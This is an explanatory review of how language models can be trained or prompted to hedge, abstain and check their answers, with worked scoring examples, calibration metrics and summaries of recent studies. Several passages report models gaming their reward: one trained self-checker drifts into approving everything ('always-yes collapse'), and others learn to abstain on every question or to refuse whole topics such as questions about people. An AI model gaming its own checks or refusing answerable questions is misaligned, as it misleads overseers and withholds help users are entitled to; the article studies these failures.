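# Training versus Prompting Language Models to Hedge and to Check Their Answers

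## What it means to hedge, to check, and to be taught either

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. Its wrong answers often sound as confident as its right ones. Two broad remedies are to hedge, which means signalling how likely an answer is to be right, and to check, which means testing the answer before giving it. Developers can ask for either behaviour in the prompt or train it into the model, and it is not obvious which works better.

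Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, so a model that has not learned it from its training text cannot work it out from anything else.

The second case is a software fault. SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 programming problems taken from issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a solution counts if the model's patch passes the project's tests. A model can easily write a patch that looks right but fails. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the benchmark gives a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty the same grade. Unlike in the birthday case, a model with access to a terminal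 can get much of the missing information by running the code.

### Hedging, abstaining and checking

To hedge is to give an answer and indicate, in words or a number, how likely it is to be right. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which hedges the birth year but states the rest flatly. To abstain is to decline to answer because the model is unsure, for example by saying "I don't know".

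Many researchers define abstention more broadly. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also counts expressions of uncertainty and refusals of harmful requests as abstention, and it uses "partial abstention" for replies that disclaim knowledge and then offer a guess. The definition affects how many abstentions a study counts. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) records abstentions and answer attempts separately, and for one of its five models, most of the abstentions it induced included an answer, which makes them closer to hedges.

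A self-check is a step in which a model tests its own answer or work before finalising it, such as redoing a sum or running a program. A model commits when it gives an answer or submits work as final. It checks to reduce its uncertainty, and hedges to tell the user about any uncertainty it has. If a model never learned someone's birthday, rereading its answer will not help, so without a search tool it can only hedge or abstain. If it has written a code patch, running tests may show whether the patch works, and hedging instead leaves the user with work the model could have done.

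Hedging and checking can also work together. In one procedure that Kalai and colleagues tested, the model answers twice independently, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, treat both as parts of metacognition, meaning awareness of one's own uncertainty and the ability to act on it. In conversation, a model acts on its uncertainty by telling the user, and a model with tools also does so by deciding when to search.

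"Real uncertainty" is ambiguous, though, because a hedge might track how often the model is right or how consistent its own answers are. Liu and colleagues measure the second. They have a judge model rate how decisively a response words each assertion, from 0 to 1, and compare that rating with the share of 20 further responses that support the assertion. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap. A wrong birthday stated without a hedge is unfaithful if the model names a new date each time, but faithful if it names the same wrong date all 20 times. A method can therefore improve faithfulness without making the model's confidence a better indicator of whether its answer is correct.

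### Four ways to change the behaviour

Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights. Adding an instruction such as "answer only if you are sure" or "check your work first" shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. This requires no training and no access to the weights. However, a standing instruction takes up part of the limited text a model can process at once, and it does so on every request. *When Context Returns* (2026) also lists added delay and serving cost. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, note that the gains from a prompt disappear when its text is removed, and Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, list sensitivity to phrasing among prompting's weaknesses.

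In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and adjust the model's weights to make such responses more likely. One recipe in the survey by Wen and colleagues replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trains the model on the edited answers. SFT requires examples and computing up front, although low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing by training only a small fraction of the parameters. A common side effect is that the model declines questions it could have answered. The trained behaviour no longer needs an instruction, but changing the prompt can still disrupt it. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuned skill that persisted when the prompt was reworded, whereas Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that one model lost its trained abstention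 when a single line was added to the prompt.

The boundary between prompting and training is also softer than it looks, because developers can train the effect of a prompt into the weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls this context distillation. Write p₀(X|C) for the original model's distribution over texts X given a prompt C, and p_θ(X) for the distribution of the model in training, which does not see the prompt. Training minimises

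L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution lies from the first. Putting the prompt back afterwards can make performance worse, according to *When Context Returns*.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example responses. The model produces several responses to a question, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the model tries the birthday question eight times, giving six wrong dates and two replies of "I don't know", and the rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. One common method compares each response's score with the average of the other seven. Each abstention scores 0.43 above that average and each wrong date 0.14 below it, so training makes abstention more likely. If all eight attempts had been wrong dates, every difference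 would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. This form of RL can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally.

RL requires sampling many responses from the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used 504 questions and 12,096 generated responses in a single run. Like SFT, RL changes the model's weights, so its effect persists across prompts, although a new prompt can still alter the behavior.

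Steering acts on activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out the usual recipe. Researchers take one set of prompts, A, that shows the behaviour they want to suppress (say, confident answering) and another, B, that shows the behaviour they want to elicit. They record the activations at one layer of the network and subtract the averages:

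v = mean activation over B − mean activation over A.

While the model runs, the operator replaces each activation x at that layer with x + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. The weights don't change. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model rarely have, and someone must choose the layer and the strength. Steering stays in effect under any prompt until the operator turns it off. Only an experiment can show whether it has the same effect on a new kind of question.

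"Direction" can therefore mean either a written instruction or an activation direction such as v. The two are related because an instruction also changes activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a form of steering and finds that it affects some tokens strongly and others barely at all. Popular steering methods do not reproduce this pattern.

### When answering pays

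How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, so the model should answer when p > t. The value t is called the confidence threshold. Plain accuracy is the case t = 0, where any chance of being right justifies a guess.

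Subtracting t from each of the three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives an equivalent rule. A right answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The rescaling changes no decision because it preserves the order of the expected scores. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

A model with p = 0.6 should answer at t = 0.5, because p is above the threshold. On the penalty scale, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, compared with zero for abstaining. At t = 0.75 it should abstain, because p is below the threshold and the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, but the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 to 3.

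Both scales lead to the same decision in every case, but the same result can look large on one and small on the other. Converting from the penalty scale to the reward scale multiplies an advantage over always abstaining by 1 − t, so a gain of 0.5 at t = 0.9 becomes 0.05.

Under this scoring, a hedged answer counts as right or wrong just as an unhedged one does. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories are deliberately simple. A hedge gives readers a probability they can compare with their own thresholds, so researchers need ways to grade the probabilities themselves.

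### Grading confidence on ten answers

A confidence figure can come from the model's own words, from agreement between repeated answers, or from P(True). To get P(True), the experimenter shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability the model gives to "True". Raw P(True) may be too high or too low, so researchers usually adjust it using a set of graded answers before comparing it with t.

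Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Three methods then attach confidence figures to the same ten answers.

| Answers | Verdict | Constant | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6–7 | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 8–10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The graded method has an error of 0 because four of its five answers at 0.8 confidence are right, as are two of its five at 0.4. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and the score reflects both calibration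 and how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

That ability is called discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The graded method gives the right answer higher confidence in 12 of the 24 possible pairs and ties in 10, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

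The last two measures apply when a threshold determines which answers the model gives. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| Measure | Constant | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Coverage at t = 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
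| Selective risk at t = 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Coverage at t = 0.75 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Selective risk at t = 0.75 | undefined | 20% | 40% |

The constant method is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. A model that attaches "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer doesn't help readers decide which ones to look up, a point Yona and colleagues make with the same figure of 0.6. The inflated method ranks every right answer above every wrong one but is poorly calibrated. Its numbers are so high that it accepts all four errors at t = 0.75.

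Inflation is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. Anyone with enough graded answers could learn to read 0.9 as "wrong", but if every answer gets 0.6, no relabelling can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that stretching or squeezing a confidence scale leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the order stays the same. When discrimination is middling, filtering out errors also removes many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, also with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

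At t = 0.75 the constant method abstains on every question, so it makes no errors and has zero coverage. Its selective risk is undefined because it has no answers to divide by. It still scores 0.75 points per question, more than the inflated method's 0.60 and slightly less than the graded method's 0.775. A low error count therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it. Real training can produce the same behavior. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports one RL run that produced a model that abstained on every training question.

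### Three tests for a more careful model

The first test is whether the model hedges, abstains or checks more than it did before. This is the easiest result to get and the easiest to overinterpret. Moon observes that telling a model it may abstain can by itself increase abstention, regardless of how likely the model is to be right.

The second test is whether the behaviour tracks correctness. A model should hedge more on wrong answers than on right ones, and its abstentions should remove more wrong answers than right ones. For prompts that state a threshold t, Moon adds a check that doesn't require knowing the model's true confidence. As t rises, coverage should never rise, and the model should not answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. A model that follows the rule will pass this check, but so will one that always abstains. Self-checks should find real errors and leave right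 answers alone. A model that ends every patch with "I have verified this" passes the first test but may fail this one completely.

The third test is whether the behaviour transfers to tasks, topics or wordings absent from training. Researchers disagree about this even for plain abstention. Wen and colleagues cite one group that considers trained abstention independent of the task and another that found it struggled to carry across domains. Tests of transfer also differ in how far they move from the training data. Terven and colleagues train at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, test at 0.65 and 0.85, and then move from one set of trivia questions to a different set of factual questions. Moving from there to a software patch would be a much larger change.

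## What theory predicts about rewards, guessing and self-checking

A language model learns to guess during pretraining, before developers try to make it careful. Kalai and colleagues explain this by comparing text generation with the easier task of deciding whether a given text is valid. They prove that a model that does badly at the easier task will also generate invalid text, even if its training data contain no errors.

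### Why pretraining produces wrong birthdays

In the easier task, half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can act as the classifier. It calls a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

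Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The term δ compares the probability the model assigns to the set of texts above the cutoff with that set's probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The model generates each error above the cutoff with probability over 1/|E|, which is at least twice that error's weight in the classification test. It generates each valid text below the cutoff with probability at most 1/|E|. If the training distribution puts a lot of probability below the cutoff, a model with a small δ must do the same, and most of that probability goes to errors.

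Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its training loss just by scaling the probabilities of all texts above the cutoff up or down. A small δ is a form of calibration, but a much weaker one than agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to every possible text has δ = 0 even though it has learned nothing from its training data.

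For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the result implies that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so the minimum error rate for them is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimator by Alan Turing, which implies that if a fifth of a sample consists of items seen only once, about a fifth of further draws will be new items. The model has no basis for answering questions about those.

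The exact lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus three terms, which are 2/364 for birthdays, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a training set of N examples, and δ. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ near zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no valid lower bound in this setting can be much above that rate.

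Kalai and Vempala proved a similar result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a setting without prompts or abstentions. The newer theorem applies even when "I don't know" counts as a valid response and is common in the training text, so adding abstentions to the pretraining data does not solve the problem. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes whether a calibrated model hallucinates from how often it does, and notes that the earlier bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

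These are lower bounds, and models also make errors for other reasons. Invented references, for example, have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though books and articles tend to be mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because models store titles less reliably than a database would. The bounds also allow for a system that never hallucinates, such as one that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a system has a large δ, which later training can produce.

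### Why accuracy scores keep the guesses

Plain accuracy sets t at 0, so even guessing a birthday at random, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than abstaining. The proof is short, and the argument depends more on how common such scoring is. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

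Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, although the benchmarks themselves don't change a model's weights. Kalai and colleagues base their argument on this incentive but do not measure how much hallucination it causes. Right-or-wrong scoring affects a model more directly when a developer uses it as the reward in RL. An abstention then scores below the average of the other responses whenever one of them is right, so training makes abstaining less likely.

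Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the prompt includes the threshold t and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. If the rule is hidden, a model can lose points by answering too rarely when the penalty is small or too often when it is large. If the rule is stated, the best policy at every threshold is to answer exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

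They tested the idea on four leading models from late 2025 by having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. With no rule stated, this procedure lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected a method that reduced errors. With a stated penalty of 1, the same procedure raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

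Kalai and colleagues also found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Without the procedure, though, all four still abstained far too little, and at penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. Users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that hedges well only when told the penalty would still guess in most conversations.

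### Learning caution from someone else's answers

Developers can also show the model examples of good hedging, but the right examples depend on which questions that model can answer correctly. Suppose a teacher, either a person or another model, replies to 100 questions, writing "I don't know" when unsure. The teacher can answer 70 correctly and the student model can answer 50, with 40 in common.

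| | Student knows the answer | Student does not |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher answers | 40 examples teach it to answer | 30 examples teach it to guess |
| Teacher abstains | 10 examples teach it to withhold | 20 examples teach it to abstain |

All 100 replies are right for the teacher, but 40 of them are wrong for the student.

Goldberg (2023) credits this argument to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who made it in a Berkeley lecture on 19 April 2023, available as Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. But the argument is older. OpenAI listed the problem among ChatGPT's limitations when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and the earliest clear statement for language models seems to be Leo Gao's 2021 forum post *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. "Behavior cloning" means imitating demonstrations.

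Ortega and colleagues worked out the underlying mathematics in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, which show a prize in every opened box but leave out what the expert knew. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

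Gao describes the same effect in text. Let h be the information the demonstrator had and the model lacks. The model learns P(x) = Σ P(x|h)P(h), and sampling from that distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of h and then writing as if the guess were known to be correct. For example, a model that has never seen a person's birthday picks a date and states it as confidently as someone who had looked it up.

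The problem extends to checking. In Gao's example, a person uses a calculator whenever mental arithmetic seems risky, despite a small penalty for using it. A model that copies this habit will use the calculator too rarely if the model is worse at arithmetic than the person, and too often if it is better. The same should hold for rereading a proof or running a test, because the demonstrations reflect how often the demonstrator needed to check.

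The Decoder reported that Schulman's example was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model already has the answer, "Solo", from pretraining, then training on the correct answer teaches it to use what it learned there. If it doesn't, the same training teaches it to make something up. Schulman expected small models that imitate ChatGPT's output to hallucinate more for this reason. Goldberg adds that they may also learn to abstain on questions that they could answer but ChatGPT couldn't.

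Goldberg concludes that truthful answering requires RL, which goes too far if it rules out all imitation. As Goldberg notes, a model may just memorise an unfamiliar answer, which does little harm. The damage comes when it generalises the habit of answering. The mismatch also disappears if developers first test the student and then write "I don't know" only where that student fails. Goldberg's definition of RL covers any method that uses an outside scoring function, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. The argument does rule out copying another model's hedges unchanged.

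### How reinforcement learning can lose the penalty

RL scores the model's own responses, so it avoids the mismatch between teacher and student. Gao argues that it also rewards calibration, since an overconfident or underconfident model receives less reward. But the usual way of computing the learning signal can remove the penalty for errors.

Terven and colleagues give a right answer a reward of 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses. If no response abstains, raising t lowers every reward and every average by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

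The table shows this calculation for two groups of four responses. The first group has one right answer and three wrong ones. The second has one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention.

| Response | Reward, t = 0.6 | Advantage, t = 0.6 | Reward, t = 0.9 | Advantage, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No abstention** | | | | |
| Right | 0.4 | +1.00 | 0.1 | +1.00 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.6 | −0.33 | −0.9 | −0.33 |
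| **One abstention** | | | | |
| Right | 0.4 | +0.80 | 0.1 | +0.70 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.6 | −0.53 | −0.9 | −0.63 |
| Abstention | 0 | +0.27 | 0 | +0.57 |

In the first group, the training signal is the same at both thresholds, although the penalty for an error is much larger at the second. In the second group, the abstention's advantage is t minus the share of the other responses that are right, here t − 1/3. Training therefore encourages abstaining when the threshold t is above that share and discourages it when t is below. This is the scoring system's optimal rule, with the group's accuracy as a rough estimate of p.

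Switching to the penalty scale raises the right answer's advantage in the first group to 2.5 at t = 0.6 and 10 at t = 0.9, which makes the updates larger. The updates still only favour right answers over wrong ones, because the group contains no abstention to reinforce.

Groups with no abstentions are common early in training if the model rarely abstains. If each response has a 1% chance of being an abstention, 96% of groups of four and 92% of groups of eight contain none. At 10%, the figures are 66% and 43%. Larger groups help, but Terven and colleagues caution that size alone does not guarantee better training. They do not claim that the cancellation explains their inconclusive RL results.

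Goldberg suggests some supervised training first, so that "I don't know" appears often enough for RL to reinforce it. A prompt that invites abstention while the model generates its training responses could have the same effect, so prompting may aid training as well as being an alternative to it. A reward that scores the model's stated probability of being correct, as in RLCR, provides a signal about confidence even when the model never abstains.

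All of this assumes that the grader marks answers correctly. OpenAI's reward models for ChatGPT predicted which of two answers a person would prefer. According to The Decoder, Schulman saw two problems with this approach. The ranking did not show how much better one answer was, and people tended to favour whatever sounded right. A model trained with such a reward model could learn to sound suitably cautious without learning when caution is warranted.

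### What a check is worth

The value of a self-check depends mainly on the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the model abstains whenever a checker rejects its answer. A lenient checker and a strict one both accept 90% of the right answers, but the lenient one accepts 80% of the wrong answers and the strict one accepts 20%.

| Per 100 answers | No check | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
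|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 70% | 72% | 91% |
| Rejected answers that were right | – | 54% | 23% |
| Mean score at t = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
| Mean score at t = 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The lenient checker improves accuracy by only two percentage points, and it rejects seven right answers along with six wrong ones. At t = 0.5, the model scores slightly worse with it than with no check. At t = 0.75 it helps, but the score of 0.73 is still below the 0.75 the model would get by abstaining on every question. The strict checker scores much higher at both thresholds. In general, abstaining on rejected answers raises the score only if t is higher than the share of those answers that were right.

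The difference comes from one ratio, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio. The starting odds are 7 to 3. The lenient checker multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the strict one by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A checker that accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so its acceptance adds no information.

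When a model checks its own work, it often accepts wrong answers because the flaw that produced them also affects the check. Suppose the strict checker still accepts 20% of ordinary slips but accepts 90% of errors from a shared blind spot, the same rate as for right answers. If six in seven errors come from the blind spot, it accepts 80% of wrong answers overall, the same as the lenient checker. Repeating the check won't help much, because the blind spot affects each check. Even if the checks were fully independent, it would take 13 lenient ones to match the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer acceptance rates from one strict check, and only a quarter of the right answers would pass all 13.

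*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "correlated priors". A model may be most overconfident when judging the responses it produces most easily, so a checker that does well on a standard test set can do badly on the model's own output. Training can make this worse if the model's approval is also its reward, because the model can then increase its reward by approving more. In one run without safeguards, accuracy on a test of instruction-following fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The paper calls the end state "always-yes collapse".

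A self-check works better when it uses something the first attempt did not. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3". The likely cause is that models process text as tokens, which hide individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Spelling can fix a counting error because the model already has the information it needs. If the model does not know a birthday, retrying until a checker accepts an answer would be harmful, because even the strict checker accepts one wrong date in five and would eventually accept one.

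### Whether the model can tell, and whether training teaches it to

These results describe the best policy for a model that has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. As Terven and colleagues note, a reward gives the model an incentive to act on its estimate but doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate.

There is some reason to expect a model's probabilities to indicate whether it knows an answer. A well-fitted model should spread its probability over many dates for a birthday it has never seen, and concentrate it on one date for Einstein's. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after RL. This suggests that later training can make a model's existing estimates less accurate. Multiple choice is a favourable case, however, because each answer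 is a single letter. In free text, the model may split its probability among many wordings of the same answer. And if the training data repeat a falsehood often enough, the model may concentrate its probability on the wrong answer.

Even if a model can estimate well whether its answer is right, training may reward a simpler rule. Goldberg warns that a model could learn to refuse questions about people rather than questions it can't answer. Suppose half the training questions are about people, where the model is right 20% of the time, and half are about geography, where it is right 90% of the time. At t = 0.6, with abstentions earning 0.6, answering everything scores 0.55 on average. Abstaining only when the answer would be wrong scores 0.82, and abstaining on every question about people scores 0.75. The last rule gets about three quarters of the possible gain without estimating whether any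 individual answer is right, but it would make the model refuse questions about people it knows well.

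## Experiments that ask models to hedge through the prompt

Experimenters have tried several kinds of prompt for making a model more cautious, often in combination:

- A general request tells the model to express uncertainty where it has some.
- A request for a number asks for a confidence, usually from 0 to 1, next to the answer.
- Permission to abstain can be a single line. A typical one, from *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), is "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'."
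- A stated payoff lists the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.
- A reflective prompt describes a way of thinking, for instance by telling the model that it is sensitive to its own doubts.

Most of these prompts make models hedge or abstain more. It is less clear how much of the extra caution falls on wrong answers.

### Hedging in words

Liu and colleagues tested general requests and reflective prompts in MetaFaith, which compares how decisively a model words each assertion with how consistently it repeats that assertion when asked again. The tests covered 16 models and ten datasets, with subjects ranging from trivia to mathematics. For each dataset, they sorted the answers into ten bands by consistency and weighted the bands equally in the average score, so a model cannot score well just by answering easy questions confidently.

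On this scale, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its score in each band equals its consistency there, which averages 0.5 across the bands. When the prompt didn't ask them to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often gave answers with no hedges.

General requests helped modestly. Liu and colleagues tried four wordings, which worked about equally well. Even when they chose the best one for each model and dataset after seeing the results, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62. GPT-4o-mini, for example, went from 0.45 to 0.52. On five models, they then tried 12 strategies that were more elaborate, including worked examples, personas and step-by-step instructions. These raised the average score by at most about 0.08 over a plain request, and none helped in every setting.

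The reflective prompts did better. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them from a master prompt that asked for one of three approaches. Some told the model to reflect on its thinking before answering, some described it as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty, and some combined that description with examples of hedging phrases. The combination worked best in early trials, so Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 models and all ten datasets. Average scores rose by up to 0.24 over a plain request, and accuracy stayed about the same. Human raters preferred the new answers to those from the plain request 83% of the time.

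Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of the combined prompt separately on PopQA, a question set that emphasises obscure facts. The scores below are for the versions that GPT-4o wrote.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General request only | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With example hedges | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| With reflective description | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
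| With both | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The reflective description alone produced most of the improvement on every model. The example hedges alone produced about half of the improvement on Gemini and more on the other models.

A model that gave every answer the same middling hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75 without distinguishing one answer from another, because the gap between decisiveness and consistency would average 0.25 across the ten bands. No score in the table is higher than 0.75. A rise from 0.5 towards 0.75 could therefore come from better-placed hedges or simply from more of them. Under the simpler prompts, Liu and colleagues checked whether average decisiveness rose with average consistency and found a statistically significant relationship in only two of the 16 models.

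A model's choice between hedges such as "probably" and "possibly" is also less informative than whether it hedges at all. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, recorded how consistent 13 models were, on average, when they used a given phrase such as "I think". They then used these averages to predict consistency on new questions. The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order across datasets, partly because unhedged sentences reliably ranked highest. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

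Later tests by overlapping teams found smaller benefits from reflective prompts. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, corrected the score for its sensitivity to how a model's confidence is distributed. On the corrected score, the MetaFaith prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.67 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.63, but their accuracy fell by three and four percentage points, respectively.

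Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that prompts asking models to hedge largely failed on models that write out long chains of reasoning. They scored the wording of each reasoning step rather than the final answer. Their result also depends on how one estimates a model's internal confidence. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.78 with estimates from token probabilities and 0.66 with estimates from repeated sampling.

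### Adding numbers, payoffs and principles

Abstentions are easier to evaluate than hedges, because an experimenter can make the model guess afterwards and see what it withheld. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a prompt that asks for a numerical confidence, announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.4 when p is above 0.7. The prompt therefore implies a confidence threshold of 0.7 without stating it.

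The table gives results on PopQA. The last column applies I-CALM's payoffs to all three prompts, using the published coverage and error rates.

| Model and prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | | | |
| Question only | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| Permission to abstain | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | | | |
| Question only | 100% | 44% | 0.11 |
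| Permission to abstain | 70% | 33% | 0.36 |
| I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 0.37 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | |
| Question only | 96% | 68% | −0.34 |
| Permission to abstain | 0.2% | 12% | 0.40 |
| I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 0.21 |

Some of this abstention is well placed. Under I-CALM, 32% of the answers Gemini gave were wrong, compared with about 44% if it had abstained at random. Judging by its forced guesses, Gemini withheld 50% of its wrong answers and 12% of its right ones under the prompt. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, a small online experiment with nine open models and 247 obscure questions, found that models given permission to leave answers blank switched from wrong answers to doubt about twice as often as from right ones.

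The amount of abstention is much harder to control. Given the same kind of permission to abstain, Gemini answered 70% of questions and Llama answered almost none. I-CALM's prompt did not make models abstain on almost everything, but all three models scored below the 0.40 they would have received for abstaining on every question. On Gemini, this longer prompt did little better than simple permission to abstain.

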